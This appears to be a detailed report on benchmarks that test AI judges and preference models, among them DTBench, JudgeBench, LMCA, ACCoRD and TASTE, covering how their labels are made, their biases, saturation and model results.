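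Here is an invented question of this kind. An AI system can either keep $10 or have $30 sent to a second system, which faces the same choice. The two systems are so similar that they make the same choice 90% of the time. What does evidential decision theory recommend? This theory ranks actions by their expected value, given that the agent takes them. If the first system gives, the second probably gives too, so giving has an expected value of 0.9 × $30 = $27. Keeping has an expected value of $10 + 0.1 × $30 = $13. The theory therefore recommends giving. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what the choice causes. The first system's choice has no effect on the second's, so keeping always leaves the first system $10 richer than giving would, and this theory recommends keeping.

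Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but they can agree on what each one recommends for the problems in DTBench, so a disputed field can still supply questions with definite answers. DTBench also has a separate set of 130 questions about which theory a model favours. These have no answer key and do not count towards the score.

Random guessing would get 40% on DTBench's 407 questions. Claude Fable 5 gets 98%, missing about eight. This score is also evidence that the answer key is mostly right, since few of its answers can be wrong unless the model makes the same mistakes as the two specialists. But DTBench can no longer show which of the best models reasons better about decision theory. Authors who must supply the key can include only questions they can answer, and models may soon be able to answer those too.

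### Pairs on which models disagree

Another way to find hard pairs is to let the models under test pick them out. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a pool of 20 language models. Ten preference models scored all the responses, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For preference models A and B and two responses to one prompt, they define

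discrepancy = |(s_A1 − s_A2) − (s_B1 − s_B2)|

where s_A1 is A's score for response 1, and so on. If A scores the responses 0.9 and 0.3 and B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. If B had scored them 0.8 and 0.2, it would be zero.

The method compares ten preference models two at a time, which gives 45 matches. For each match, it selects the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy between the two models, 450 in total. A stronger general model, Claude Sonnet 4, then chooses the better response in each pair. A preference model wins the pair if it made the same choice and its opponent did not. A Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into a ranking. Labelling every possible pair would have taken 10,000 judgements. The rankings stayed much the same over five runs with different prompts and responses, and varied far more when the researchers chose pairs at random.

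The top model, a Skywork scorer with 27 billion parameters, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. The bottom one, a newer Skywork scorer with 8 billion parameters, agreed on 24.9%, although it ranks much higher on RewardBench 2. These rates only measure how the models compare with one another, though Luo and colleagues treat them as a measure of absolute reliability. When two models prefer different responses, exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so the rates must average close to 50% however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%.

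Pairs that divide models may still be easy for people. Three researchers in language processing labelled 200 of the selected pairs, and their majority choice matched Claude's on 94.5% of them. In one published example, the question is what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses correctly explain that lemmings do not commit mass suicide and that a 1958 Disney film spread the myth. A Skywork scorer preferred the shorter response, and Claude preferred the longer one. Luo and colleagues see a bias towards short answers in such cases, but a reader in a hurry might well prefer the shorter response too.

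GPQA's difficulty depends on what trained people know, not on which models exist at the time. The discrepancy method also leaves out pairs on which all ten models make the same mistake with similar scores, because the discrepancy is close to zero. Expert authors can avoid this omission.

### Tests made from one model's failures

Builders often make a test harder by keeping only the questions that a current model fails, but this can distort comparisons. Suppose that models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and make their errors independently. If the builder keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%, even though they are equally accurate on the full set.

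JudgeBench showed a milder effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and GPT-4o 56.6% on pairs that GPT-4o had written. Tan and colleagues then made another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. On these, Claude fell to 44.8% and GPT-4o only to 53.9%, so their order reversed. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the bias but think it affects only the model that wrote the responses.

Earlier evidence suggests that filtering questions with one model can also affect related models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test sets with one model and then ranked others. Models with the same pretrained base as the filter fell several places, except for the weakest, which stayed at the bottom. Questions can favour one family of models even without such a filter. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites a comparison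 of Llama and Qwen models that were nearly tied on two benchmarks. Choosing different questions from the same benchmarks could put either family ahead by six to eleven points.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that filtering also removes skills that current models have already mastered, even if the task requires them. A later model that lacked one of those skills would not score lower for it. The selection rule for GPQA Diamond uses only human results, so it doesn't favour any family of models.

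### Solving the problem instead of judging the answer

A judge can do well on these benchmarks by working out the answer itself and choosing the response that matches, without weighing up either response. Nobody can do this for a research proposal or an argument about free will, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the judge would handle them.

JudgeBench's results fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the problems as well as judge the responses, and overall the two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. Mathematics and programming, however, gave opposite results:

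| Model | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged | Programming: solved | Programming: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

A judge that solves the problem itself and picks the response matching its answer will be right whenever its own answer is right. When its answer is wrong, it will choose the incorrect response if that response makes the same mistake, and otherwise it has to guess. Its judging score should therefore be somewhat higher than its solving score, as was the case for all four models in mathematics. Matching hardly works in programming because two correct programs can look quite different, so the judge has to trace what each one does. All four models judged programs worse than they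 wrote them. Gemini's 26.2% is about what random guessing would score when a judge has to pick the correct response in both orders of presentation.

The question-by-question comparison in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) suggests that models judge other models' answers more accurately when they can answer the question themselves. But in *S2J* (2025), judges still gave wrong verdicts on 14 to 37% of the problems they could solve, because they solved problems less well when asked to judge. Training judges to solve the problem before giving a verdict narrows this gap between solving and judging, but it raises scores through problem-solving ability, which doesn't help when a question has no solution to find.

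Li and colleagues distinguish between verdicts that a judge can read off the text and verdicts it has to derive. JEV did almost as well as GPT-6 when the supplied evidence was enough to show whether an answer was true, but it was 14 points behind on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Much of the large gap between the two judges on JudgeBench is therefore probably due to a difference in how well they derive answers.

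They also gave three judges 200 general responses with no reference to check them against. Human annotators had marked half of the responses as containing made-up claims. GPT-5.4, which had scored 90.9% on JudgeBench, got 56.0% of these right, with an average confidence of 0.96. The test is imperfect because the claims were checkable in principle and some of the labels may be wrong. Among the answers the reviewer checked in another part of the same dataset, GPT-6 and JEV had both contradicted the label on 26, and the evidence failed to support 24 of those labels. Still, a developer who had seen only the JudgeBench score would not have expected GPT-5.4 to do so badly.

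Low scores on checkable questions are easier to interpret. A judge that can't recognise the correct solution to a physics problem is unlikely to be a good judge of physics proposals. RM-Bench's comparison of styles is also relevant to open questions, where polished writing can mislead a judge too. But a judge that hasn't solved the problem may be swayed by formatting more easily than one that has, because it has no answer of its own to rely on. Builders could test this by reporting each judge's accuracy on the questions it can't solve, although the best models would have few such questions.

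### Contamination and saturation

Test questions that are public can end up in training data. Tan and colleagues suspect this is how preference models reached 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and programming pairs, since many developers train on the dataset that the mathematics pairs came from. They took JudgeBench's reasoning and mathematics problems from LiveBench, which releases new questions every month, and anyone can apply their procedure to newer questions. But the original 350 pairs do not change, and Li and colleagues still used them in 2026. Luo and colleagues have a language model rewrite their prompts, so a preference model that has trained on the originals is not tested on exactly the same text. DTBench's questions were mostly original, but they too can end up in training data once they are public.

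A test can also become useless because models have become good at it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the best models. It adds that this need not be bad, because saturation of a valid test means that models can do the task. GPQA Diamond has reached that point. It has 198 questions, so a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the top fifteen models on the Vals AI leaderboard are within 3 points of one another. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 gets all but 24 pairs right.

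Both pair benchmarks are still useful for testing trained scorers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test a new design. Three of the older scorers in its comparison get between 67 and 69% on RM-Bench and between 58 and 64% on JudgeBench.

As scores approach the maximum, a larger share of the apparent errors comes from wrong labels. Li and colleagues picked out 311 items, from JudgeBench and two other benchmarks, on which at least ten of 13 other judges had disagreed with the label. GPT-6 matched the label on only 9.6% of these, and many of the labels were questionable. A judge that did much better on such items might be exceptionally good, or it might have been trained on the labels.

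Cooper and colleagues plan to retire saturated benchmarks from their index and add new ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the classic design itself is obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that experts can do in several hours and do better than AI, with answers that are easy to grade. Builders now have to give up at least one of these features. One option is to use problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check, as in Epoch AI's own FrontierMath: Open Problems, so that grading stays objective even if the problem's author doesn't know the answer. Another is to accept work that is hard to grade and rely on people who already judge such work, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked solutions by AI systems. Only the second option works for questions with no agreed answer,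 and the labels then depend again on what experts think.

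## Expert ratings of arguments on questions without agreed answers

Cooper and colleagues had experts rate arguments on questions that have no agreed answer. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has 560 texts called positions, which make a claim or argue for one, and 1,461 arguments against them, called critiques. Experts have given the critiques 2,140 sets of ratings, and the test is to have a model rate the critiques too.

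Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They hope that AI systems will help with problems that experiments can't settle, such as how to govern advanced AI, and they want to measure whether models reason well enough to do so. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the blogger williawa (2026) objects to this aim, arguing that current AI systems are safe partly because they are weak at this kind of reasoning.

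### Why an argument can be easier to judge than a conclusion

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Bob objects that the theory fails if the universe contains infinite welfare, since adding to an infinite total doesn't make it larger. Nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides can see that Bob's objection is a real problem if Alice ignored infinite cases and nearly irrelevant if she limited the theory to finite ones.

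Cooper and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an argument against a text is easiest to judge when the text states its claims clearly. They also point out that philosophers on both sides of an unsettled debate often accept the same arguments as important, and that textbooks teach the arguments more than the answers.

Their project also assumes that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. In support, they observe that people typically form their views on philosophical topics by considering arguments. This shows that people rely on arguments, but not that arguments lead them to the truth.

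### Seven criteria

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

| Criterion | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true, giving more weight to statements that matter more to it |
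| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | What share of the text adds nothing to the argument (lower is better) |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point (1) or makes several independent ones (0) |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

To illustrate centrality, suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and Z is true if either is. Z then has a 75% chance. A critique that disproves X lowers this to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of a believer's confidence that the critique should remove. The rater starts with this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score.

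The rubric also has rules for several matters on which reasonable judges might differ. Raters give no credit for strength to an appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject dualism, or to a point that anyone who held the position would already have considered ("priced in", in the rubric's terms). If a position has two equally plausible readings, raters judge the critique mainly by the one on which it does worse. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers correctness but usually not strength.

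A judge that treats expert consensus as evidence will lose marks on LMCA even if it reasons well. In the original paper's tests, the basic prompt described only the overall score, so the models may have made some errors because the prompt left out the other rules.

### A strong and a weak critique

One position in the dataset is that the following argument derives an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises appear to state plain facts, and the conclusion is a moral claim.

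Two critiques open with the same words, accepting that the argument is valid but denying that it gets from "is" to "ought". The weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports a belief, just as someone can report that a neighbour believes the earth is flat without claiming that it is. The strong critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

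Three experts rated both critiques:

| Criterion | Weak critique | Strong critique |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.95–1.00 |

The critiques reach the same verdict on the argument and are about equally clear, so a judge can tell which is better only by checking which premise is at fault. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the weak critique 0.9 overall because it accepted the critique's claim that the first premise contains a hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

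### How the team built the dataset

Of the 442 positions in an earlier version, 168 came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and 68 mainly from language models. Most of the rest came from philosophy coursework, other datasets or the team. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

Language models wrote about half of the critiques in that version. To find difficult ones, the team generated many and had its best model judges rate them. It then chose by hand from critiques the judges disagreed on and critiques they rated highly, rightly or wrongly. This kind of selection can disadvantage the models that served as judges, as it did in JudgeBench.

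Rating a critique of a short position takes about 5 to 15 minutes, and rating a critique of a long position can take more than half an hour. Raters don't see who or what wrote a critique, although they can often tell when a language model did. They work alone at first. If two raters give widely different ratings, they discuss why, and either may add a revised rating. The dataset also keeps the original rating, so users can see what the discussion changed.

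### The validation set

To find out how much experts agree, the team randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43, and a sixth rated 23. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to revise a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted loss, in which Δ is the difference between the two ratings:

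loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the human rater finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count toward the loss. Claude Opus 4 rated the weak critique about Aunt Dahlia higher than Emery Cooper did, by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

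The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often divide the same judgement differently between the two. For a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, one rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave 0.35 overall.

After the discussions, each rater's loss against the panel's average was between 0.058 and 0.069. Before them, it had been between 0.081 and 0.127 against the same final average. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a loss of 0.169. This comparison flatters the humans, because each rater's own final ratings are part of the average. A fairer one uses Cooper's first ratings as the gold labels and the other experts as held-out raters:

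| Expert | Critiques rated | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three experts were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, although for Kastner the margins of error overlap.

Most of the large disagreements in the validation set arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion narrowed nearly all of them to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters agreed closely on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, as the project's central idea predicts. But the team never had the same people rate the conclusions of the debates, so the test can't measure how much subjectivity the method removes.

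Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it's odd to call someone born without legs free to walk, but call someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. How strong it seems depends on what the reader already thinks freedom is, so judging the argument was hardly easier than judging its conclusion.

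Another concerned a proposal to relocate households so that every district matches the country's ethnic mix. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who made the proposal would already have considered this objection.

### From ratings to a score

Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score on the public leaderboard is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model's score therefore doesn't drop if its ratings are all too high by the same amount.

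Cooper and colleagues explain why simpler measures mislead. If every expert rating were 0 or 1, a model that also answered 0 or 1 and was right 80% of the time would have a mean squared error of 0.20. It could reduce this to 0.16 by answering 0.17 and 0.83, without understanding the arguments any better. In their 2025 tests, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every argument the average overall rating of just over 0.3.

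The noise ceiling, estimated from the agreement between experts, is 85. By the usual formula, this means about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences between critiques.

Their other measure is more relevant to testing preference models. It compares critiques of the same position and penalises each wrongly ordered pair by the gap between the expert's ratings. The penalty is 0.7 for reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2, but only 0.02 for reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43. Over 856 pairs, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. The expected error of random ratings is half the average gap, so GPT-5 ordered about 77% of pairs correctly when pairs are weighted by their gaps. Two small models did no better than random.

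Extended reasoning made little difference in 2025. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guess that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. Reasoning may now help more. In a small test from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up project on the same dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 with reasoning and 0.065 without it.

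### Judging by style

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on the dataset by recognising who wrote a text instead of judging its quality. Long critiques that the team wrote are almost always strong, and critiques by language models tend to be weak.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests this indirectly by training Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to predict the expert ratings. Training on a few hundred critiques closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8 on critiques Qwen had not seen. Most of the gain came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. Before training, Qwen gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the worst model-written critiques in one test set and to 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

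This could mean that the model had learned to give lower ratings to text that sounds like a language model. To test this, the researchers had it rate reworded versions of the critiques, and the improvement remained. Results were mixed on Mandarin translations, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. When the researchers trained for four times as long on one split, the error on translations fell from 0.098 to 0.055, close to the 0.053 on the English originals.

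So the model had not just memorised English phrasing. It could still be using cues that remain after rewording and translation, such as how specific a critique is, and the researchers accept that their tests don't rule this out. Specificity is probably a reasonable cue in most cases, but a judge that relied on it would fail on a detailed but wrong critique.

### One main rater

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other experts also rated some of them, but outside the validation set there are too few of these extra ratings to cover half the critiques. At least 950 critiques have only one rating, so the gold label for each of them is one person's opinion.

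The critique about legs, for example, has an average rating of 0.63 from four people. If Cooper alone had rated it, its label would be 0.35, and a preference pair with another critique rated 0.50 would be reversed.

The team's main reply is that Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner came closer to Cooper's ratings than the best model did. Using one main rater also has the advantage that a single person applies one standard throughout, whereas a group adds differences in leniency. If that rater is equally harsh on every critique, their order doesn't change. Some of the error in Cooper's first ratings also seems to have come from carelessness. On the validation set, when she took a second look before any discussion, her loss against the panel's final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077.

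However, the comparison raters are close colleagues. Four of the six people on the validation panel co-wrote the paper, and the other two appear in its acknowledgements. They may share training, interests and intuitions, and any discussion of earlier ratings would have brought their standards closer. All three experts who rated the Aunt Dahlia example called the strong critique a complete refutation. A defender of the criticized position could reply that whether a person's beliefs are all true is an ordinary fact about that person, and philosophers from another tradition might have given this reply some weight. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. They could test this by giving the rubric and a sample of critiques to philosophers who have never worked with them.

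Relying on one person also makes the ceiling harder to interpret. The estimate of 85 treats disagreement between experts as noise, but a model trained on Cooper's ratings could learn her habits of judgement and score above 85 without being better at judging arguments. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges. This catches only mistakes that the models did not share, so it may have moved the labels slightly towards those models' ratings.

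Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because they have to request the data from Redwood Research, though restricted access makes it less likely that the critiques end up in training data. The paper prints the full rubric and several rated examples, including some on which the raters never agreed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, scores models on 747 human-written critiques from the dataset, using the weighted loss and a single reference rater. Epoch AI publishes LMCA results but takes them from the team's own leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

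### Consistency as a test without gold labels

The same team's second benchmark, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), tests whether separate copies of a model give probabilities or preferences that are consistent with each other. It doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of an argument.

In an invented example, one copy gives a 30% chance that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious. Another gives a 35% chance both that it would be conscious and that governments will one day grant it rights. The combined claim can't be more likely than the simple one, so at least one answer is wrong, whatever the truth about consciousness. Someone who bet on these numbers would pay 35 cents for a $1 bet on the combined claim and sell a $1 bet on the simple claim for 30 cents, losing at least 5 cents in every possible outcome.

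According to Cooper and colleagues, language models wrote the benchmark's nearly 14,000 constraints, which fall into 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The team then approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards a model's published score. Experts are still involved, but only to confirm that the statements have the logical relationship the constraint specifies.

Consistency is only weak evidence that a judge is good, although inconsistency does count against it. A judge that always prefers the longer of two proposals will never have circular preferences, and neither will a trained scorer, even if its scores have nothing to do with quality. A model that answers 50% to everything also passes the test in the example, though it would fail if asked about three possibilities of which exactly one must be true, because its answers would add up to 150%.

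Forecasting allows a direct check because the outcomes eventually become known. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) changed a set of forecasts by the smallest amount that made them perfectly consistent. Because the real outcomes satisfy the same constraints, the smallest such change can't increase the total squared error, but here it barely reduced it. The forecasts may have been nearly consistent to begin with, but most of their error clearly came from something other than inconsistency.

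A consistency test must also allow for small deviations. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' probabilities for pairs of statements were approximately coherent, but at most 0.21% of the pairs met every condition exactly.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine their benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, in which LMCA counts for 60% and ACCoRD and DTBench's decision theory questions count for 20% each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. They estimate the index's ceiling at 91, based on a score of 85 on LMCA and perfect scores on the other two (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91).

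Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Two of the index's six creators work at Anthropic. The best models are close to the maximum on DTBench, which makes them look closer to the ceiling on the index than they are on its main component, LMCA. If Opus 5 did about as well on DTBench as Claude Fable 5, which got 98% of the questions right, its average on the other two benchmarks, with LMCA weighted three times as heavily as ACCoRD, was about 68, against a ceiling of about 89.

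Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027, and they are very uncertain about ACCoRD. They hope to add a test of how well models write critiques. One model would write a new critique of a position, and another would rate it after seeing the rubric and the expert ratings of existing critiques.

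The UK AI Security Institute wants benchmarks whose scores don't simply follow general ability. In the 2025 tests on LMCA, newer and larger models usually did better, and the ranking resembled those of general benchmarks. The index has a few exceptions to that pattern. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other benchmarks in August 2026, but each scored below another model from the same company on the index.

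## Expert preferences between research proposals

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Judging a proposal takes knowledge of the field as well as careful reading, because the reader has to estimate whether the experiments will work and whether the results will matter.

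### Where the proposals came from

The project began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which one or two people spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred questions that might have inspired it. One is the question about prompt injection benchmarks that miss new attacks. Baig and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or that gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

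Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question in 20 batches of four, usually with summaries of different papers to keep the batches varied. It graded the proposals and kept the best from each batch. A model rated how closely each of the remaining 20 resembled any of the 93 human proposals, since this resemblance had turned out to be a usable proxy for quality. An AI agent used these ratings to pick three proposals per question, while people commented on the variety of its choices. Finally, a model expanded and compressed each proposal ten times, and a model judge chose the best version. The 135 finished proposals were about 280 words long.

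### Ten researchers, two rounds of scores

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four to each question. For the prompt injection question, the four researchers worked alone, reading the three proposals and giving each an overall score. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 2 meant an idea that was surprisingly good for a model but weak for a person. A 3 meant something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, a 4 meant a fellow's idea on a good day, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time researcher who mentors fellows. The researchers also rated their confidence on the question as weak, medium or strong.

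Under the rubric, the experts were to ignore how directly a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did so well enough. They were to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already carried out, and to overlook details a team could fix later, such as the choice of dataset.

The four researchers then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, after which each researcher submitted revised scores. The pairs didn't confer with each other, so each could serve as a check on the other.

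The researchers rarely used the top of the scale. Of 1,071 overall scores from both rounds, 20 were fives and 776 were twos or threes. Much of the task's difficulty comes from this bunching, since a researcher who gives two proposals a 3 and a 2 may reverse the scores on another day.

### From scores to 92 pairs

Each gold label in TASTE comes from one researcher's revised scores. A pair of proposals enters the benchmark only if that researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. The table shows how often researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the preference at each stage.

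| Preferences kept | Same question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | – |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 54% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 64% |
| Also at least two points apart | 83% | 79% |
| Also no proposal in more than ten pairs | 82% | 76% |

The second column exists because the filters left so few pairs in the first. The 45 questions yield 135 pairs of proposals that answer the same question. Four researchers scored each pair, giving 540 judgements, of which only 19 passed both filters. But a researcher who gave a proposal on prompt injection a 4 and a proposal on another topic a 2 has also expressed a preference, and counting these comparisons across questions added 147 pairs.

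Four proposals dominated the resulting 166 pairs, appearing 21 to 40 times each. Baig and colleagues capped every proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs, 18 on the same question and 74 on different ones. Overall agreement on the 92 pairs is 77%. This figure depends somewhat on which pairs the cap removed. When the team simulated random removals, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

### Whether the remaining pairs are hard

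The filters discard ties, hesitant judgements and proposals of similar quality. Most of a research manager's decisions involve such cases, because the hard choice is usually between two decent ideas. A model that did well on TASTE would show that it can tell a good proposal from a weak one when a confident expert sees a wide gap.

People still find these pairs difficult. For 85 of the 92 pairs, the outside researchers' scores showed a clear preference on at least some comparisons. For 16 of those 85 pairs, most of these comparisons contradicted the gold label, and for another six they were evenly split. For each of these pairs, a confident expert had seen a difference as large as the one between a fellow's good idea and something weak for a human.

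The four proposals that the cap was meant to limit also contribute a lot to the 77% agreement, because they still appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Agreement is about 70% on the other 52 pairs, which implies roughly 87% on those 40. Researchers evidently agree that a few proposals stand out, and agree less about the rest. The 52 pairs still provide a usable signal, since 70% agreement implies an accuracy of about 82% by the agreement formula.

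### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model read the rubric and two proposals and gave the probability that the expert had scored the first one higher. The team averaged these probabilities over both orders of the proposals and over two versions of the prompt, one that showed the original questions and one that hid them. The table shows some of the results.

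| Model | All pairs | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60% | 31% | 47% | 69% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 33% | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 67% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 22% | 39% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 28% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 22% | 56% | 47% | 43% |
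| Average of all 19 | 52% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 54% |

The ranking in the first column means very little. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the scores vary about as much as they would if all 19 judges had tossed coins. Their standard deviation is 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 for coin tosses. Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively old model, did well mainly on pairs containing the four dominant proposals, and its score dropped noticeably without them.

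Other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, a gain of about eleven pairs. When it rated each proposal without seeing the other, its score rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with effort in both formats. Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions is also more than three standard errors above chance, although this is the best of 38 such figures and the pairs overlap.

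Small changes to the prompt affected scores as much as the choice of model did. The standard prompt asks the model to predict the preferences of one researcher, identified only by a code such as R1. When the prompt asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Without the rubric, Fable 5 scored 46%.

Examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments had mixed effects. Kimi K3 reached 66% with examples and the rubric, while Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' written justifications suggest that they used the examples to work out each researcher's habits. According to one, R1 "clusters at 3" and gives an occasional four only for concrete security measurements and certain kinds of training work. Knowing these habits may help to predict R1's scores, but they have little to do with whether a proposal is good.

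### What the models got wrong

Some models were sensitive to the order of the two proposals. Reversing it moved Fable 5's probabilities by about 4 percentage points on average and Qwen3.7-Max's by 25. Part of Qwen's shift was unrelated to order, since asking it again in the same order moved its probabilities by 16 points. Averaging over both orders removes the systematic preference for one position, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

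The same-question columns of the table show a larger error. When two proposals answered the same question and the models could see it, the models matched the expert only 33% of the time on average, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%. Hiding the question raised the average to 47%. Baig and colleagues attribute the low agreement to an instruction-following bias, in which the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, contrary to the rubric's instructions. Among five leading models, this consideration was the basis for 42% of the justifications on same-question pairs and 5% on the others.

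If the researchers had ignored this feature, as the rubric asked, relying on it should have pulled the models towards 50%, not below it. Researchers may instead count directness against a proposal. One of them disliked a plan for studying jailbreaks because it was "just executing the prompt". For the team whose benchmarks miss new attacks, the most direct answer is to build a benchmark with newer attacks, and a researcher may well see that as the first idea anyone would have. However, there are only 18 same-question pairs, and the models probably make the same few mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

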